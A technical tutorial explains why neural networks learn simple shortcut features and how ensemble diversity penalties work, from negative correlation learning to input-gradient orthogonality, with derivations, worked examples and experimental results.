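# Training ensembles whose members rely on different features: input-gradient orthogonality and related diversity penalties

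## Why a network learns one feature when several would do

An ensemble combines the outputs of several machine-learning models that perform the same task, usually by averaging them. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, because the mistakes then partly cancel. The models are called members, a term also used when many models are trained so that one can be kept, with no averaging. The standard way to create members is to train the same neural network design several times from different random starting weights, each set determined by a number called the seed. The resulting networks have different weights but often use the same information in the input. Diversity penalties are meant to make them use different information.

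In many collections of bird photographs, the birds are flying, so a bird's shape and a blue sky appear together. Each is a feature, a property of the input that predicts the label. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, ask whether a classifier should infer the label "bird" from the shape or from the sky. If the two always coincide in the training data, a classifier that detects blue is as accurate there as one that detects beaks and wings, but only the second would recognise a pigeon photographed on a pavement. That photograph is out-of-distribution data, meaning test data from a different distribution than the training data. The sky is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people mean to use the model.

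### Underspecification and the input gradient

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those predictors behave differently on data from outside that distribution. They compare underspecification to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. Fitting a linear model with more weights than training examples means solving such a system.

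Let $x_1$ record how blue the background is and $x_2$ how bird-like the outline is, each as $+1$ or $-1$, and let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a bird. In the training photographs $x_1 = x_2 = y$ without exception. A linear model computes

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

and it reproduces every label exactly when $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. That is one equation for two unknowns. Here are three of the infinitely many solutions:

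| Model | Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Output on a training bird, $x = (1, 1)$ | Output on the pigeon, $x = (-1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | $(1, 0)$ | $1$ | $-1$ |
| Shape | $(0, 1)$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| Mixed | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $1$ | $0$ |

No output on a training photograph tells the three apart. Their input gradients do. The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of a model's output with respect to each component of its input, here

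$$\nabla_x f = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\right) = (w_1, w_2).$$

A small change $\delta$ in the input changes the output by $\nabla_x f \cdot \delta$, so the gradient shows how sensitive the output is to each input. The sky model's gradient is $(1, 0)$, so a bluer background raises its output and a different outline has no effect. The shape model's gradient is $(0, 1)$. The two gradients are orthogonal because their dot product is zero, so the input change that raises one model's output fastest does not change the other's.

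A neural network's input gradient has one entry per pixel value. It varies from image to image and describes only the effect of small changes to each image. Computing it takes little compute because backpropagation, the procedure that trains the network, also produces it. Teney and colleagues chose it because, as the table shows, the training loss makes all members give the same outputs at the training points, so the members can differ only in how their outputs change as the input moves away from those points.

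### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that gradient descent can learn the same feature every time, even when many solutions exist. Training with more random seeds may therefore never produce a shape detector. Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient-trained networks to use the simplest predictive feature and ignore equally predictive complex ones. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. A coordinate with all positive examples on one side and all negatives on the other needs one piece. If positives and negatives alternate in five bands along the coordinate (a "5-slab"), the boundary needs four.

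Each image in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset stacks two small pictures, a handwritten digit from MNIST and a photograph of an object from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. There are 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Each half predicts the label, and a network given only the photographs reaches 95.4% accuracy.

To find out what a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly drawn image, which breaks that half's link to the label. They then measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1.0 means perfect separation of the classes and 0.5 means chance. Scrambling the digits lowered the score to between 0.50 and 0.54, while scrambling the photographs left it at 1.00. Such a network relies almost entirely on the digit, so it labels an image of a car next to a one "truck".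 The result was the same for four standard convolutional architectures and three different choices of digits and objects.

Shah and colleagues tested the effect of training settings on synthetic coordinates, not images. They varied the optimiser and the activation function, added dropout and weight decay, and scaled the starting weights from a tenth of their normal size to ten times it. The networks used only the simple coordinate throughout. A network with 2,000 hidden units, given one linear coordinate and 249 complex ones, used only the linear one. The bias also lowered accuracy on ordinary test data. When the linear coordinate had 95% predictive power and the slabs predicted perfectly, networks settled at about 95% accuracy, although the same architectures reached about 100% without the linear coordinate. Training a network on slabs alone first weakened the bias, but the network still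 started using the linear coordinate once it was added.

Training from different random seeds spreads ensemble members across features of similar simplicity, but does not stop them from all relying on one that is much simpler. In the synthetic tests, plain ensembles of independently trained networks improved accuracy when every coordinate was an equally simple 5-slab, presumably because different seeds settled on different slabs. They did not improve it when one coordinate was simpler than the rest. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks differing only in their random seed behaved very differently on stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. This seems to conflict with the results above, but the two are consistent once the relative simplicity of the features is taken into account.

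MNIST-CIFAR has only two features, so two members that rely on different ones are enough to cover it. Teney and colleagues built a harder version, a collage of four blocks: an MNIST digit, a house number from the street-photograph collection SVHN, an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each block shows one of two preselected classes, and in the training data all four predict the same binary label. Each of the four test sets keeps one block predictive and randomises the other three, so accuracy on it shows whether a model uses that block.

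They ranked the blocks by difficulty by training a small fully connected network on data in which only one block was predictive. Its accuracy was 99.7% on MNIST, 89.7% on SVHN, 77.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 68.7% on CIFAR-10, and these figures serve as upper bounds for any method that uses the same network. When they trained the network on the full collages from 32 seeds, in five repetitions, it used the digit every time and stayed at chance on the other three test sets. Of the common regularisers they tried, only dropout changed those scores, raising them to between 53% and 55%.

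The features in the collages occupy separate regions of the image, which matters for judging any result on them. Two models that use different blocks have gradients on different pixels, so their gradients are orthogonal. In a photograph, a bird's outline and the sky behind it meet at the same pixels, so models that use different features can still have overlapping gradients.

### Why the simple feature wins

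In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) repeated the MNIST-CIFAR test with a four-layer fully connected network. Exchanging the digit classes while keeping the labels drove the error to nearly 100%, and exchanging the photographs changed nothing. The result was the same with Muon, a newer optimiser that gives relatively larger updates to less prominent directions. Yunis argues that examples the network already classifies well produce very small gradients, so the network learns little more from them. With the usual cross-entropy loss on two classes, the size of an example's gradient at the output equals one minus the probability the network assigns to the right label. That is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.001 once the digit alone has brought the probability to 99.9%, which leaves little gradient for learning from the photograph.

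Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study why the network learns the digit first. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another, and its eigenvalues set the speed of learning. Along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the error shrinks like $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the training time. For linear networks, they proved that a shortcut shared by most training examples has a large eigenvalue. Such features also account for a larger share of the output after convergence. This remained true when a debiasing method controlled the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the data, so gradient descent's known tendency towards large margins cannot be the only cause.

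Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A model costs $L$ bits to write down, plus $D$ excess bits for each of the $N$ training examples because its predictions are imperfect. Setting the totals for a simple shortcut $s$ and a complex feature $c$ equal gives the dataset size at which the complex feature becomes the cheaper choice:

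$$N^* = \frac{L_c - L_s}{D_s - D_c}.$$

On coloured digits with adjustable noise, the training-set sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. According to the formula, no amount of further data of the same kind would make a network switch on MNIST-CIFAR, because the shortcut predicts every label, so $D_s = 0$ and the denominator cannot be positive.

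When a shortcut is imperfect, as most real ones are, training choices have some influence on how much a network relies on it. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that a network trained on coloured digits learned the colour quickly, while the digit became dominant only later. Noise in the inputs strengthened the shortcut, and smaller batches weakened it. However, networks can still rely on an imperfect shortcut when better features are available. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), networks learn from a few low-frequency components of an image (its broad, smooth variation), although the many high-frequency components predict the label better.

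### What the training data cannot settle

Suppose some method produces both a sky detector and a shape detector. The training photographs and their labels would be the same if the task had been to find blue skies, so the two models have equal training loss and accuracy, and they tie on any other score that depends only on their predictions for these photographs. A randomly split validation set does not help to tell them apart, and neither do more photographs from the same source, because both come from the same distribution and contain the same coincidence.

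A rule for picking one model, such as "take the more complex one", is an assumption about the task that has to come from outside the data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) note in *Predicting is not Understanding* that shape should count for more than texture in recognising birds, while the opposite priority makes sense for traffic signs or for segmenting medical images.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a harder case, in which the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use the unwanted feature. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things the image does not show, so a member that ignores the ink will score worse on ordinary validation data. Keeping only the members with the highest validation accuracy will therefore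 discard the member that is needed.

A diversity penalty can therefore supply candidates, but choosing among them requires information from outside the training distribution, such as a few labelled examples from the setting where the model will be used or an expert's inspection of what each member responds to. Teney and colleagues see a practical advantage in needing this information only after training, since many rival methods need extra information during training, such as a record of the environment each example came from.

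The penalty can act on weights, representations, input gradients or predictions. Weights are the least promising, because renumbering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not the function it computes, so distance between two members' weights doesn't guarantee that they compute different functions. A penalty on representations, the activations of the hidden layers, makes one member's activations less similar to another's or less statistically dependent on them. Input gradients can differ even when two members agree on every training prediction, as the sky and shape models do. A penalty on predictions is the most direct, because the user wants members whose predictions differ on new data. On the training data, though, all accurate members give nearly the same answers, so such a penalty must either sacrifice some fit there or encourage disagreement on other inputs.

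## Penalising similar predictions: negative correlation learning

The earliest diversity penalties act on the members' predictions. They come from regression, where one can calculate exactly how far disagreement among members lowers the error of their average prediction.

### The ambiguity decomposition

Let $M$ members predict $f_1, \dots, f_M$ for an example with target $y$, and let the ensemble output their mean, $\bar f$. Each member's error splits into its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the target:

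$$f_i - y = (f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - y).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

$$\frac1M\sum_i (f_i-y)^2 = \frac1M\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2 + (\bar f-y)^2 + 2(\bar f-y)\,\frac1M\sum_i (f_i-\bar f).$$

The last sum is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel. Moving one term across leaves the ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1995:

$$\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{ensemble's error}} = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i (f_i-y)^2}_{\text{members' mean error}} - \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

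If the target is 10 and two members predict 8 and 13, their squared errors are 4 and 9, with a mean of 6.5. The ensemble predicts 10.5, which is 2.5 away from each member, so the ambiguity is 6.25. Subtracting the ambiguity from the mean error leaves 0.25, the ensemble's squared error. If the members had predicted 12 and 13, their squared errors would still have been 4 and 9, but the ambiguity would have been only 0.25 and the ensemble's squared error 6.25.

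The ambiguity does not involve the target, so it can also be computed on unlabelled inputs. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often cite the result as the reason all ensembles work, although it holds only for squared error and an arithmetic mean.

### The penalty and its strength

In *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999), Liu and Yao trained all members of an ensemble at the same time and penalised each for deviating from the mean in the same direction as the others. A companion paper, *Simultaneous training of negatively correlated neural networks* (1999), gives the purpose as making the networks specialise. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, write the loss of member $i$ as

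$$e_i = \tfrac12 (f_i-y)^2 + \lambda\,p_i, \qquad p_i = (f_i-\bar f)\sum_{j\neq i}(f_j-\bar f).$$

The penalty looks like a measure of correlation between members, but it is simpler than that. All the deviations sum to zero, so the others' deviations always add up to $-(f_i-\bar f)$, and

$$p_i = -(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

Averaged over the members, this penalty is the negative of the ambiguity. Each member lowers its penalty by moving its prediction further from the ensemble mean, on whichever side it already lies.

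Liu and Yao treated $\bar f$ as a constant when they differentiated the loss, which gives the gradient

$$\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial f_i} = (f_i-y) - \lambda(f_i-\bar f).$$

Training lowers a prediction when its gradient is positive and raises it when its gradient is negative. For the members that predict 8 and 13, with a target of 10, the gradients change with the strength $\lambda$ as follows.

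| Strength $\lambda$ | Gradient for the member at 8 | Gradient for the member at 13 | Effect of a small step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-2$ | $3$ | Each moves towards the target |
| 0.5 | $-0.75$ | $1.75$ | The same, more slowly |
| 1 | $0.5$ | $0.5$ | Both move down |
| 2 | $3$ | $-2$ | Each moves away from the target |

At $\lambda = 0$ the members train separately. At $\lambda = 1$ the member's own prediction drops out of the gradient and leaves $\bar f - y$, the error of the ensemble, so the ensemble trains as one large model. The member at 8 moves down even though it is already too low, because the ensemble's prediction is too high.

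Anyone who copies a value of $\lambda$ from a paper should check how the gradient was computed. Brown and colleagues showed that differentiating a penalty of $-\gamma(f_i-\bar f)^2$ without holding $\bar f$ constant gives $\lambda = 2\gamma(1-1/M)$. If a software library instead differentiates the sum of all the members' losses, then $\lambda = 2\gamma$, and the ensemble is already training as one model at $\gamma = 0.5$.

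Above 1 the loss has no minimum. Taken over all members, training with strength $\lambda$ minimises

$$\text{mean error} - \lambda\cdot\text{ambiguity} = (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{mean error} + \lambda\cdot\text{ensemble's error}.$$

If two members predict $y+c$ and $y-c$, the ensemble's error is zero and the mean error is $c^2$. The loss is then $(1-\lambda)c^2$, which falls without limit as $c$ grows if $\lambda > 1$. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* that the same happens with almost any unbounded loss. With cross-entropy, for example, one member can give the right class a probability close to zero, which makes its own loss very large while the ensemble's stays moderate. Earlier work on regression had put the limit on $\lambda$ at $M/(M-1)$, the point above which moving one member's prediction away while the others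 stay fixed can lower the loss. That limit is too high because two members' predictions can move in opposite directions.

For two members the older limit is 2, and Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) did see training break there in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*. They trained pairs of small classifiers on points in a plane. At low penalty strengths the two decision boundaries were identical, as if there were no penalty. At strengths of 2 or more, one of the classifiers fell to random guessing. To get a pair that was both accurate and different, they had to search between 1 and 2 for the highest strength at which both classifiers still labelled 90% of the training points correctly.

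Even at a penalty strength of exactly 1, the method tends to fit noise. *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* attributes this to the ensemble being, at that strength, a single machine trained without regularisation. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, describe the diversity penalty as inverse regularisation because it raises the ensemble's capacity, whereas weight decay would lower it. The penalty is therefore a poor choice for an ensemble that already overfits.

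The early results were mixed. Brown and colleagues reported significant improvements over regression ensembles whose members were trained separately. In *Diversity creation in local search for the evolution of neural network ensembles*, Duell, Fermin and Yao (2006) examined the parts of an evolutionary method for designing classifier ensembles that used the penalty, and found that training the members independently gave the same accuracy and diversity.

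### Covariance, and losses other than squared error

The ambiguity decomposition describes one set of trained members on one example. To predict how an ensemble will do on average, imagine repeating the training many times with new data samples or new seeds, and write $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over these repetitions. The variance of a mean of $M$ quantities is $1/M^2$ times the sum of their $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances. Ueda and Nakano (1996) used this to obtain the bias-variance-covariance decomposition,

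$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-y)^2\big] = \overline{\text{bias}}^{\,2} + \frac1M\,\overline{\text{var}} + \Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\overline{\text{covar}},$$

where the bias is how far the members' average prediction lies from the target, $\overline{\text{var}}$ is the average variance of a member, and $\overline{\text{covar}}$ is the average covariance between two of them. With five members of variance 1, the last two terms add 0.2 to the error if the members vary independently. If their covariance is 0.9, the terms add 0.92, and the ensemble is hardly better than one member.

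Brown and colleagues worked out how the two decompositions are related. If the members' predictions vary more from one training run to the next while their covariance stays the same, the mean error rises by the full increase in variance, but the ambiguity rises by only $1-1/M$ of it. The ensemble therefore gets worse even though its measured diversity goes up. With bias and variance fixed, the ensemble improves only if the covariance between members falls.

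Wood and colleagues extended this kind of accounting to other losses, including cross-entropy and the Poisson loss used for counts. Whenever a loss has a bias-variance decomposition in which the terms simply add up, they proved that

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}.$$

Diversity is the ambiguity averaged over training runs, where the loss function measures how far each member is from the ensemble. For squared error, "bias" in this formula means the squared distance from the target, averaged over the members.

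The formula requires the members to be combined in a particular way, which depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, it is a normalised geometric mean of the probabilities, which is the same as averaging the logits (the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities). If two members assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97 to a class, the combined probability is about 0.90, whereas the ordinary mean is 0.835. Most practitioners use the ordinary mean. The ensemble's cross-entropy is then still never higher than the members' average, but the size of the gain depends on the true label.

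When error is the fraction of examples misclassified, the benefit of combining classifiers cannot be measured without labels, whatever the combining rule. Suppose three classifiers vote on a two-class problem and one dissents. If the majority is right, the members' average error is 1/3 and the ensemble's error is 0. If the majority is wrong, the average error is 2/3 and the ensemble's error is 1. The members disagree equally in both cases, but in the second, voting raises the error.

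Diversity has a minus sign in the loss, but increasing it lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay the same, and most ways of changing the members change those too. When Wood and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden units gave much more diverse ensembles than networks with 100, but the ensembles performed worse because the smaller networks had higher bias and variance. In their tests, diversity explained nearly all the gain in accuracy from averaging when only the number of members changed, with a squared correlation above 0.99. The squared correlation fell to about 0.59 when they kept ten decision trees and varied the trees' depth.

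If all members share an architecture and training procedure, diversity cannot exceed their average variance, and averaging does not reduce their bias. Averaging therefore cannot correct a shortcut that every member learns. For example, if every seed produces a sky detector, all members output $-1$ for the pigeon on the pavement, whose target is $+1$. Their variance and covariance on that photograph are zero, so the error is entirely bias and adding more seeds would not reduce it.

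Members that differ systematically can do better. The shape model outputs $+1$ for the pigeon, so its squared bias is 0, while the sky model's is 4. The mean of the two is 2, but an ensemble of both models outputs 0 and has a squared bias of 1. Wood and colleagues call the difference between the mean squared bias and the ensemble's squared bias the disparity of the ensemble. However, an output of 0 leaves the ensemble undecided, and the shape model alone would have been right.

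### Differences that cancel out

Since the ensemble's error is what matters to someone who averages, training on it directly looks like the obvious choice. Jeffares and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with eight architectures and three to ten members per ensemble. They compared joint training on the loss of the averaged probabilities ($\lambda = 1$) with independent training ($\lambda = 0$), and measured the accuracy of the averaged prediction in both cases. Independent training won every time, by between 4.2 and 13.6 percentage points. Four of the eight comparisons:

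| Network | Members | Trained independently | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |

Their explanation is a degenerate solution they named learner collusion. Suppose all members compute the same function $f$ and each adds its own constant, $f_i = f + c_i$, where the constants sum to zero. The ensemble still outputs $f$. The mean error and the ambiguity both rise by the average of the $c_i^2$, so the two increases cancel at $\lambda = 1$. With a target of 10, members at 60 and $-40$ then have the same loss as two members at 10. Independent training would remove the constants, but joint training leaves them free to grow, which raises the measured diversity even though the members differ only by constants.

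They looked for signs of this in small networks trained on tabular regression data, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Diversity on the test set stayed low for most of the range and rose sharply near $\lambda = 1$, often to well above the ensemble's own error. They then subtracted from each member its average offset from the ensemble, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged. In the jointly trained ensembles, this typically removed around half of the diversity, so that half came only from constants added to the members' predictions. The rest may include offsets that vary from example to example, which the subtraction does not remove. They also deleted a random 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at test time. The error jumped for values of $\lambda$ near 1 and barely changed for other values, as one would expect if some members' errors had been cancelling others'.

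On one dataset of Facebook posts, the explosion in diversity barely worsened the ensemble's test error. Jeffares and colleagues suspect that a single input column contains nearly all the information in that dataset, so genuine diversity would not have helped either. On image classification, however, joint training widened the gap between training and test loss.

A high diversity score from a jointly trained ensemble therefore means little by itself. Removing the constant offsets and deleting a few members are easy checks that need only the members' predictions and some test labels.

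### Why confident classifiers suffer

Strengths below 1 avoid the worst of this but can still reduce accuracy. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles, most with four members, on four image datasets, using four different penalties on the similarity of predictions. Encouraging diversity improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it reduced accuracy in 61% and made no significant difference in another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49% accuracy without a penalty, 71.10% at a strength of 0.5 and 70.16% at 0.9 (on the same scale as $\lambda$ above). When disagreement was penalised instead, 74% of 149 ensembles of large networks did at least as well as without a penalty.

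The explanation is that a probability cannot exceed 1. In regression, one member can overshoot and another undershoot, so predictions of 9 and 11 still average to a target of 10. But if two classifiers both give the right class a probability of 0.99, they can disagree noticeably only if at least one becomes less confident, which lowers the average. Large networks are confident and correct on most images, so there is no room for useful disagreement on most images.

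A penalty would do no harm if it made the members disagree only on images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which the penalty had produced the most disagreement and found that an ordinary ensemble classified most of them correctly. Two further results fit the explanation. Large regression networks did benefit from the penalty, and it did less harm to classifiers trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme probabilities.

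They also tested whether diversity helps when it doesn't make the members worse, using over a thousand ensembles of networks they had trained independently or obtained already trained. Mixing architectures helped slightly when the members were equally good, but choosing better members helped far more, even though the best networks made nearly identical predictions. The same held on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with blur, noise and other corruptions.

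This is strong evidence against forcing large classifiers to disagree on their training data when their predictions will be averaged. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because none of these test sets removes a spurious correlation that all the members might rely on. Corrupted photographs, for example, still show birds against skies. Abe and colleagues also did not test penalties on gradients, representations or weights.

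### Training separately or in sequence

To prevent cancelling offsets, Jeffares and colleagues favour training members separately, so that no member's loss depends on another's output. Separate training is hard to beat for plain accuracy, but it does not help with the problem of the four-block collages, where 32 separately trained networks all used the digit.

Some methods train the members one after another instead. In 1996, before Liu and Yao, Rosen penalised each new network for errors that correlated with those of the networks already trained. Boosting, the best-known sequential method, trains each new member to focus on the mistakes of the earlier ones. Because the earlier members are fixed, they cannot move away from the new one as it trains. But a network that relies on a perfect shortcut makes no mistakes on the training data, so Rosen's penalty is zero and boosting has nothing to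 correct.

Partial joint training may be worth trying for small networks. With a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Jeffares and colleagues got their lowest test loss at intermediate strengths of joint training. They also tried to make full joint training work by dropping a random share of the members from every batch. This reduced the false diversity, but the attempt failed because each member saw less data and became weaker.

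More recent work treats the amount of diversity as an adjustable setting. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, Suteu and Şerban (2026) train members that share almost all their weights and differ mainly in how strongly each uses the shared network's internal channels. One parameter controls how many members use each channel, and changing it moves the ensemble between higher accuracy and better-calibrated probabilities. Differences in channel use and differences in predictions had a correlation of about 0.85. Suteu and Şerban acknowledge that the members can weight the shared features differently but cannot learn different ones. For example, no setting would produce a shape detector if the shared network had never learned to detect shape.

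### Different predictions, same feature

All these penalties compare numbers that the members output on training examples, and such numbers are a poor guide to which feature produced them. Go back to the bird photographs, where $x_1$ is the sky, $x_2$ is the shape, and both equal the label in training. Consider two pairs of models:

| Pair | Outputs on a training bird | Ambiguity in training | Outputs on the pigeon | Input gradients |
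|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+0.5$ and $x_1-0.5$ | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | $-0.5$ and $-1.5$ | $(1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 and 1 | 0 | $-1$ and $1$ | $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ |

Both models in the upper pair detect sky. Their outputs differ on every training photograph, so the penalty counts them as diverse, but both get the pigeon wrong. A user would want the lower pair, but the penalty gives it no credit. The penalty also does not help training find such a pair. For two identical sky detectors, the term $-(f_i-\bar f)^2$ and its gradient with respect to the weights are both zero, so the penalty does not push either model towards using the shape. Once the models differ a little, changing the constant that each network adds to its output is a much easier way to increase the difference than learning to recognise beaks.

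The penalty is slightly more useful when the shortcut is imperfect. If 5% of the training birds stand on grass, a sky detector and a shape detector disagree on those images, which lowers the penalty. But two sky detectors with offset outputs lower it just as readily.

The two-dimensional experiments of Ross and colleagues show the same thing in trained networks. They built datasets with wide gaps between the clusters, so that two classifiers could label every training point identically and disagree everywhere in the gaps. Networks trained from different random starts drew nearly the same boundary. Negative correlation learning, with its strength carefully tuned, shifted the boundaries sideways through the training points, which reduced accuracy somewhat, but did not change how they ran through the gaps.

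## Penalising aligned input gradients: derivation and computation

Ross and colleagues penalise two members for responding alike to small changes in the input, rather than comparing their outputs at the training points. This reverses the ranking of the two pairs of bird models. The pair of sky detectors now gets the largest possible penalty, and the pair with one sky detector and one shape detector gets none.

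### From a search to a dot product

Let $f$ and $g$ be two models that each output one number, such as the log-odds of "bird" (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "not bird"). Start at an input $x$ and search all realistic inputs within a small distance $\varepsilon$ for the one with the highest $g$. Call it $x_{g\max}$. "Realistic" means on the data manifold, the lower-dimensional set of inputs that real data occupy within the space of all possible inputs. The models are locally independent at $x$ if

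$$f(x_{g\max}) = f(x)$$

however small the search distance becomes. In other words, the small change that most increases $g$ leaves $f$ as it was. The definition assumes that $g$ has a non-zero gradient at $x$, since otherwise no direction increases it fastest. Two linear models whose inputs can vary freely are locally independent exactly when their decision boundaries are orthogonal.

If a pair falls short of this, the size of the failure is the average squared change in $f$:

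$$\text{IndepErr}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x_{g\max})-f(x))^2\big].$$

A training loss could include this error directly, but every training step would then need an inner search for $x_{g\max}$ at each example. Projected gradient descent can do this search by repeatedly taking a small step up the gradient of $g$ and moving the result back whenever it leaves the allowed neighbourhood. Each small step needs another pass through the network, so the search takes a lot of compute.

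Ross and colleagues avoid the search by letting $\varepsilon$ shrink towards zero. Over a very short distance $g$ is almost linear, so it rises fastest along its gradient:

$$x_{g\max} \approx x + \varepsilon\nabla g(x).$$

Over the same distance $f$ is almost linear too, which gives

$$f(x_{g\max}) - f(x) \approx \varepsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x).$$

The approximation replaces the search with one gradient per model. It lets the input move in any direction, including directions that don't lead to realistic photographs, which matters a great deal for images.

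The dot product depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. Ross and colleagues found it helped to divide by both lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle. If $\nabla f = (3,4)$ and $\nabla g = (4,3)$, the dot product is 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$. A step of length 0.1 along $\nabla g$ is $(0.08, 0.06)$. It raises $g$ by 0.5 and $f$ by 0.48, while the best step of that length for $f$ would raise $f$ by 0.5. The cosine is therefore the increase in $f$ from a small step along $\nabla g$, divided by the largest increase in $f$ that a step of the same length could produce.

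Squaring the cosine, as in the independence error, treats rises and falls in $f$ alike. The loss for the whole ensemble is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid f_m(x))\big] + \lambda \sum_{\ell\neq m}\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2(\nabla f_m(x),\nabla f_\ell(x))\big].$$

The penalty does not involve the label $y$, so it can also use unlabelled inputs.

### The same penalty from random noise

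*Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2018) had earlier derived the squared cosine in a different way. It calls two models locally independent at $x$ if their outputs are statistically independent when small random noise perturbs $x$.

Add Gaussian noise $\delta$ to the input, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every component and no correlation between components. For small $\sigma$ the outputs change by $\nabla f\cdot\delta$ and $\nabla g\cdot\delta$. Their variances are $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$ and $\sigma^2\|\nabla g\|^2$, and their covariance is $\sigma^2\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla g$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations cancels $\sigma$:

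$$\text{Corr} = \frac{\nabla f\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla f\|\,\|\nabla g\|} = \cos(\nabla f,\nabla g).$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells about another, and it is zero only if they are independent. It equals the sum of the two separate entropies minus the joint entropy. The entropy of $n$ jointly Gaussian variables with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is $\tfrac12\ln\big((2\pi e)^n|\Sigma|\big)$. The constants cancel, and

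$$I = \tfrac12\ln\frac{\text{Var}_f\,\text{Var}_g}{\text{Var}_f\,\text{Var}_g-\text{Cov}^2} = -\tfrac12\ln(1-\cos^2).$$

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) give the full proof in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. It requires the two changes to be jointly Gaussian, because zero correlation would not otherwise guarantee independence. They meet this condition because both are linear functions of the same noise.

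For the gradients $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, each change has variance 0.25 and the covariance is 0.24, so the correlation is again 0.96. The mutual information is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.9216)$, or about 1.27 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A cosine of 0.5 would give only 0.14 nats.

Mutual information and the squared cosine rise together and are both zero at orthogonality, so minimising either favours orthogonal gradients. Near alignment, mutual information grows without limit, while the squared cosine levels off at 1. The slope of the squared cosine at an angle $\theta$ is $-\sin 2\theta$, which is zero when the gradients coincide, so this penalty would not push apart two members with the same starting weights.

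Two models can be locally independent even if they use the same inputs. One of the 2018 paper's test pairs is $2ab$ and $a^2-b^2$, for inputs $a$ and $b$. Both functions depend on both inputs, but their gradients, $(2b,2a)$ and $(2a,-2b)$, have a dot product of zero everywhere.

### The training loop

Training all members together takes these steps:

1. Give the members different random starting weights.
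2. Draw one mini-batch of examples and feed it to every member.
3. Compute each member's outputs and its ordinary prediction loss.
4. Differentiate each member's chosen output with respect to the input, separately for each example, and keep the record of the computation so that the result can itself be differentiated.
5. Flatten each gradient into a vector. For every pair of members, compute the squared cosine at each example, then average over the mini-batch.
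6. Multiply the sum over pairs by $\lambda$, add the prediction losses, and differentiate the total with respect to all the weights.
7. Update every member and repeat.

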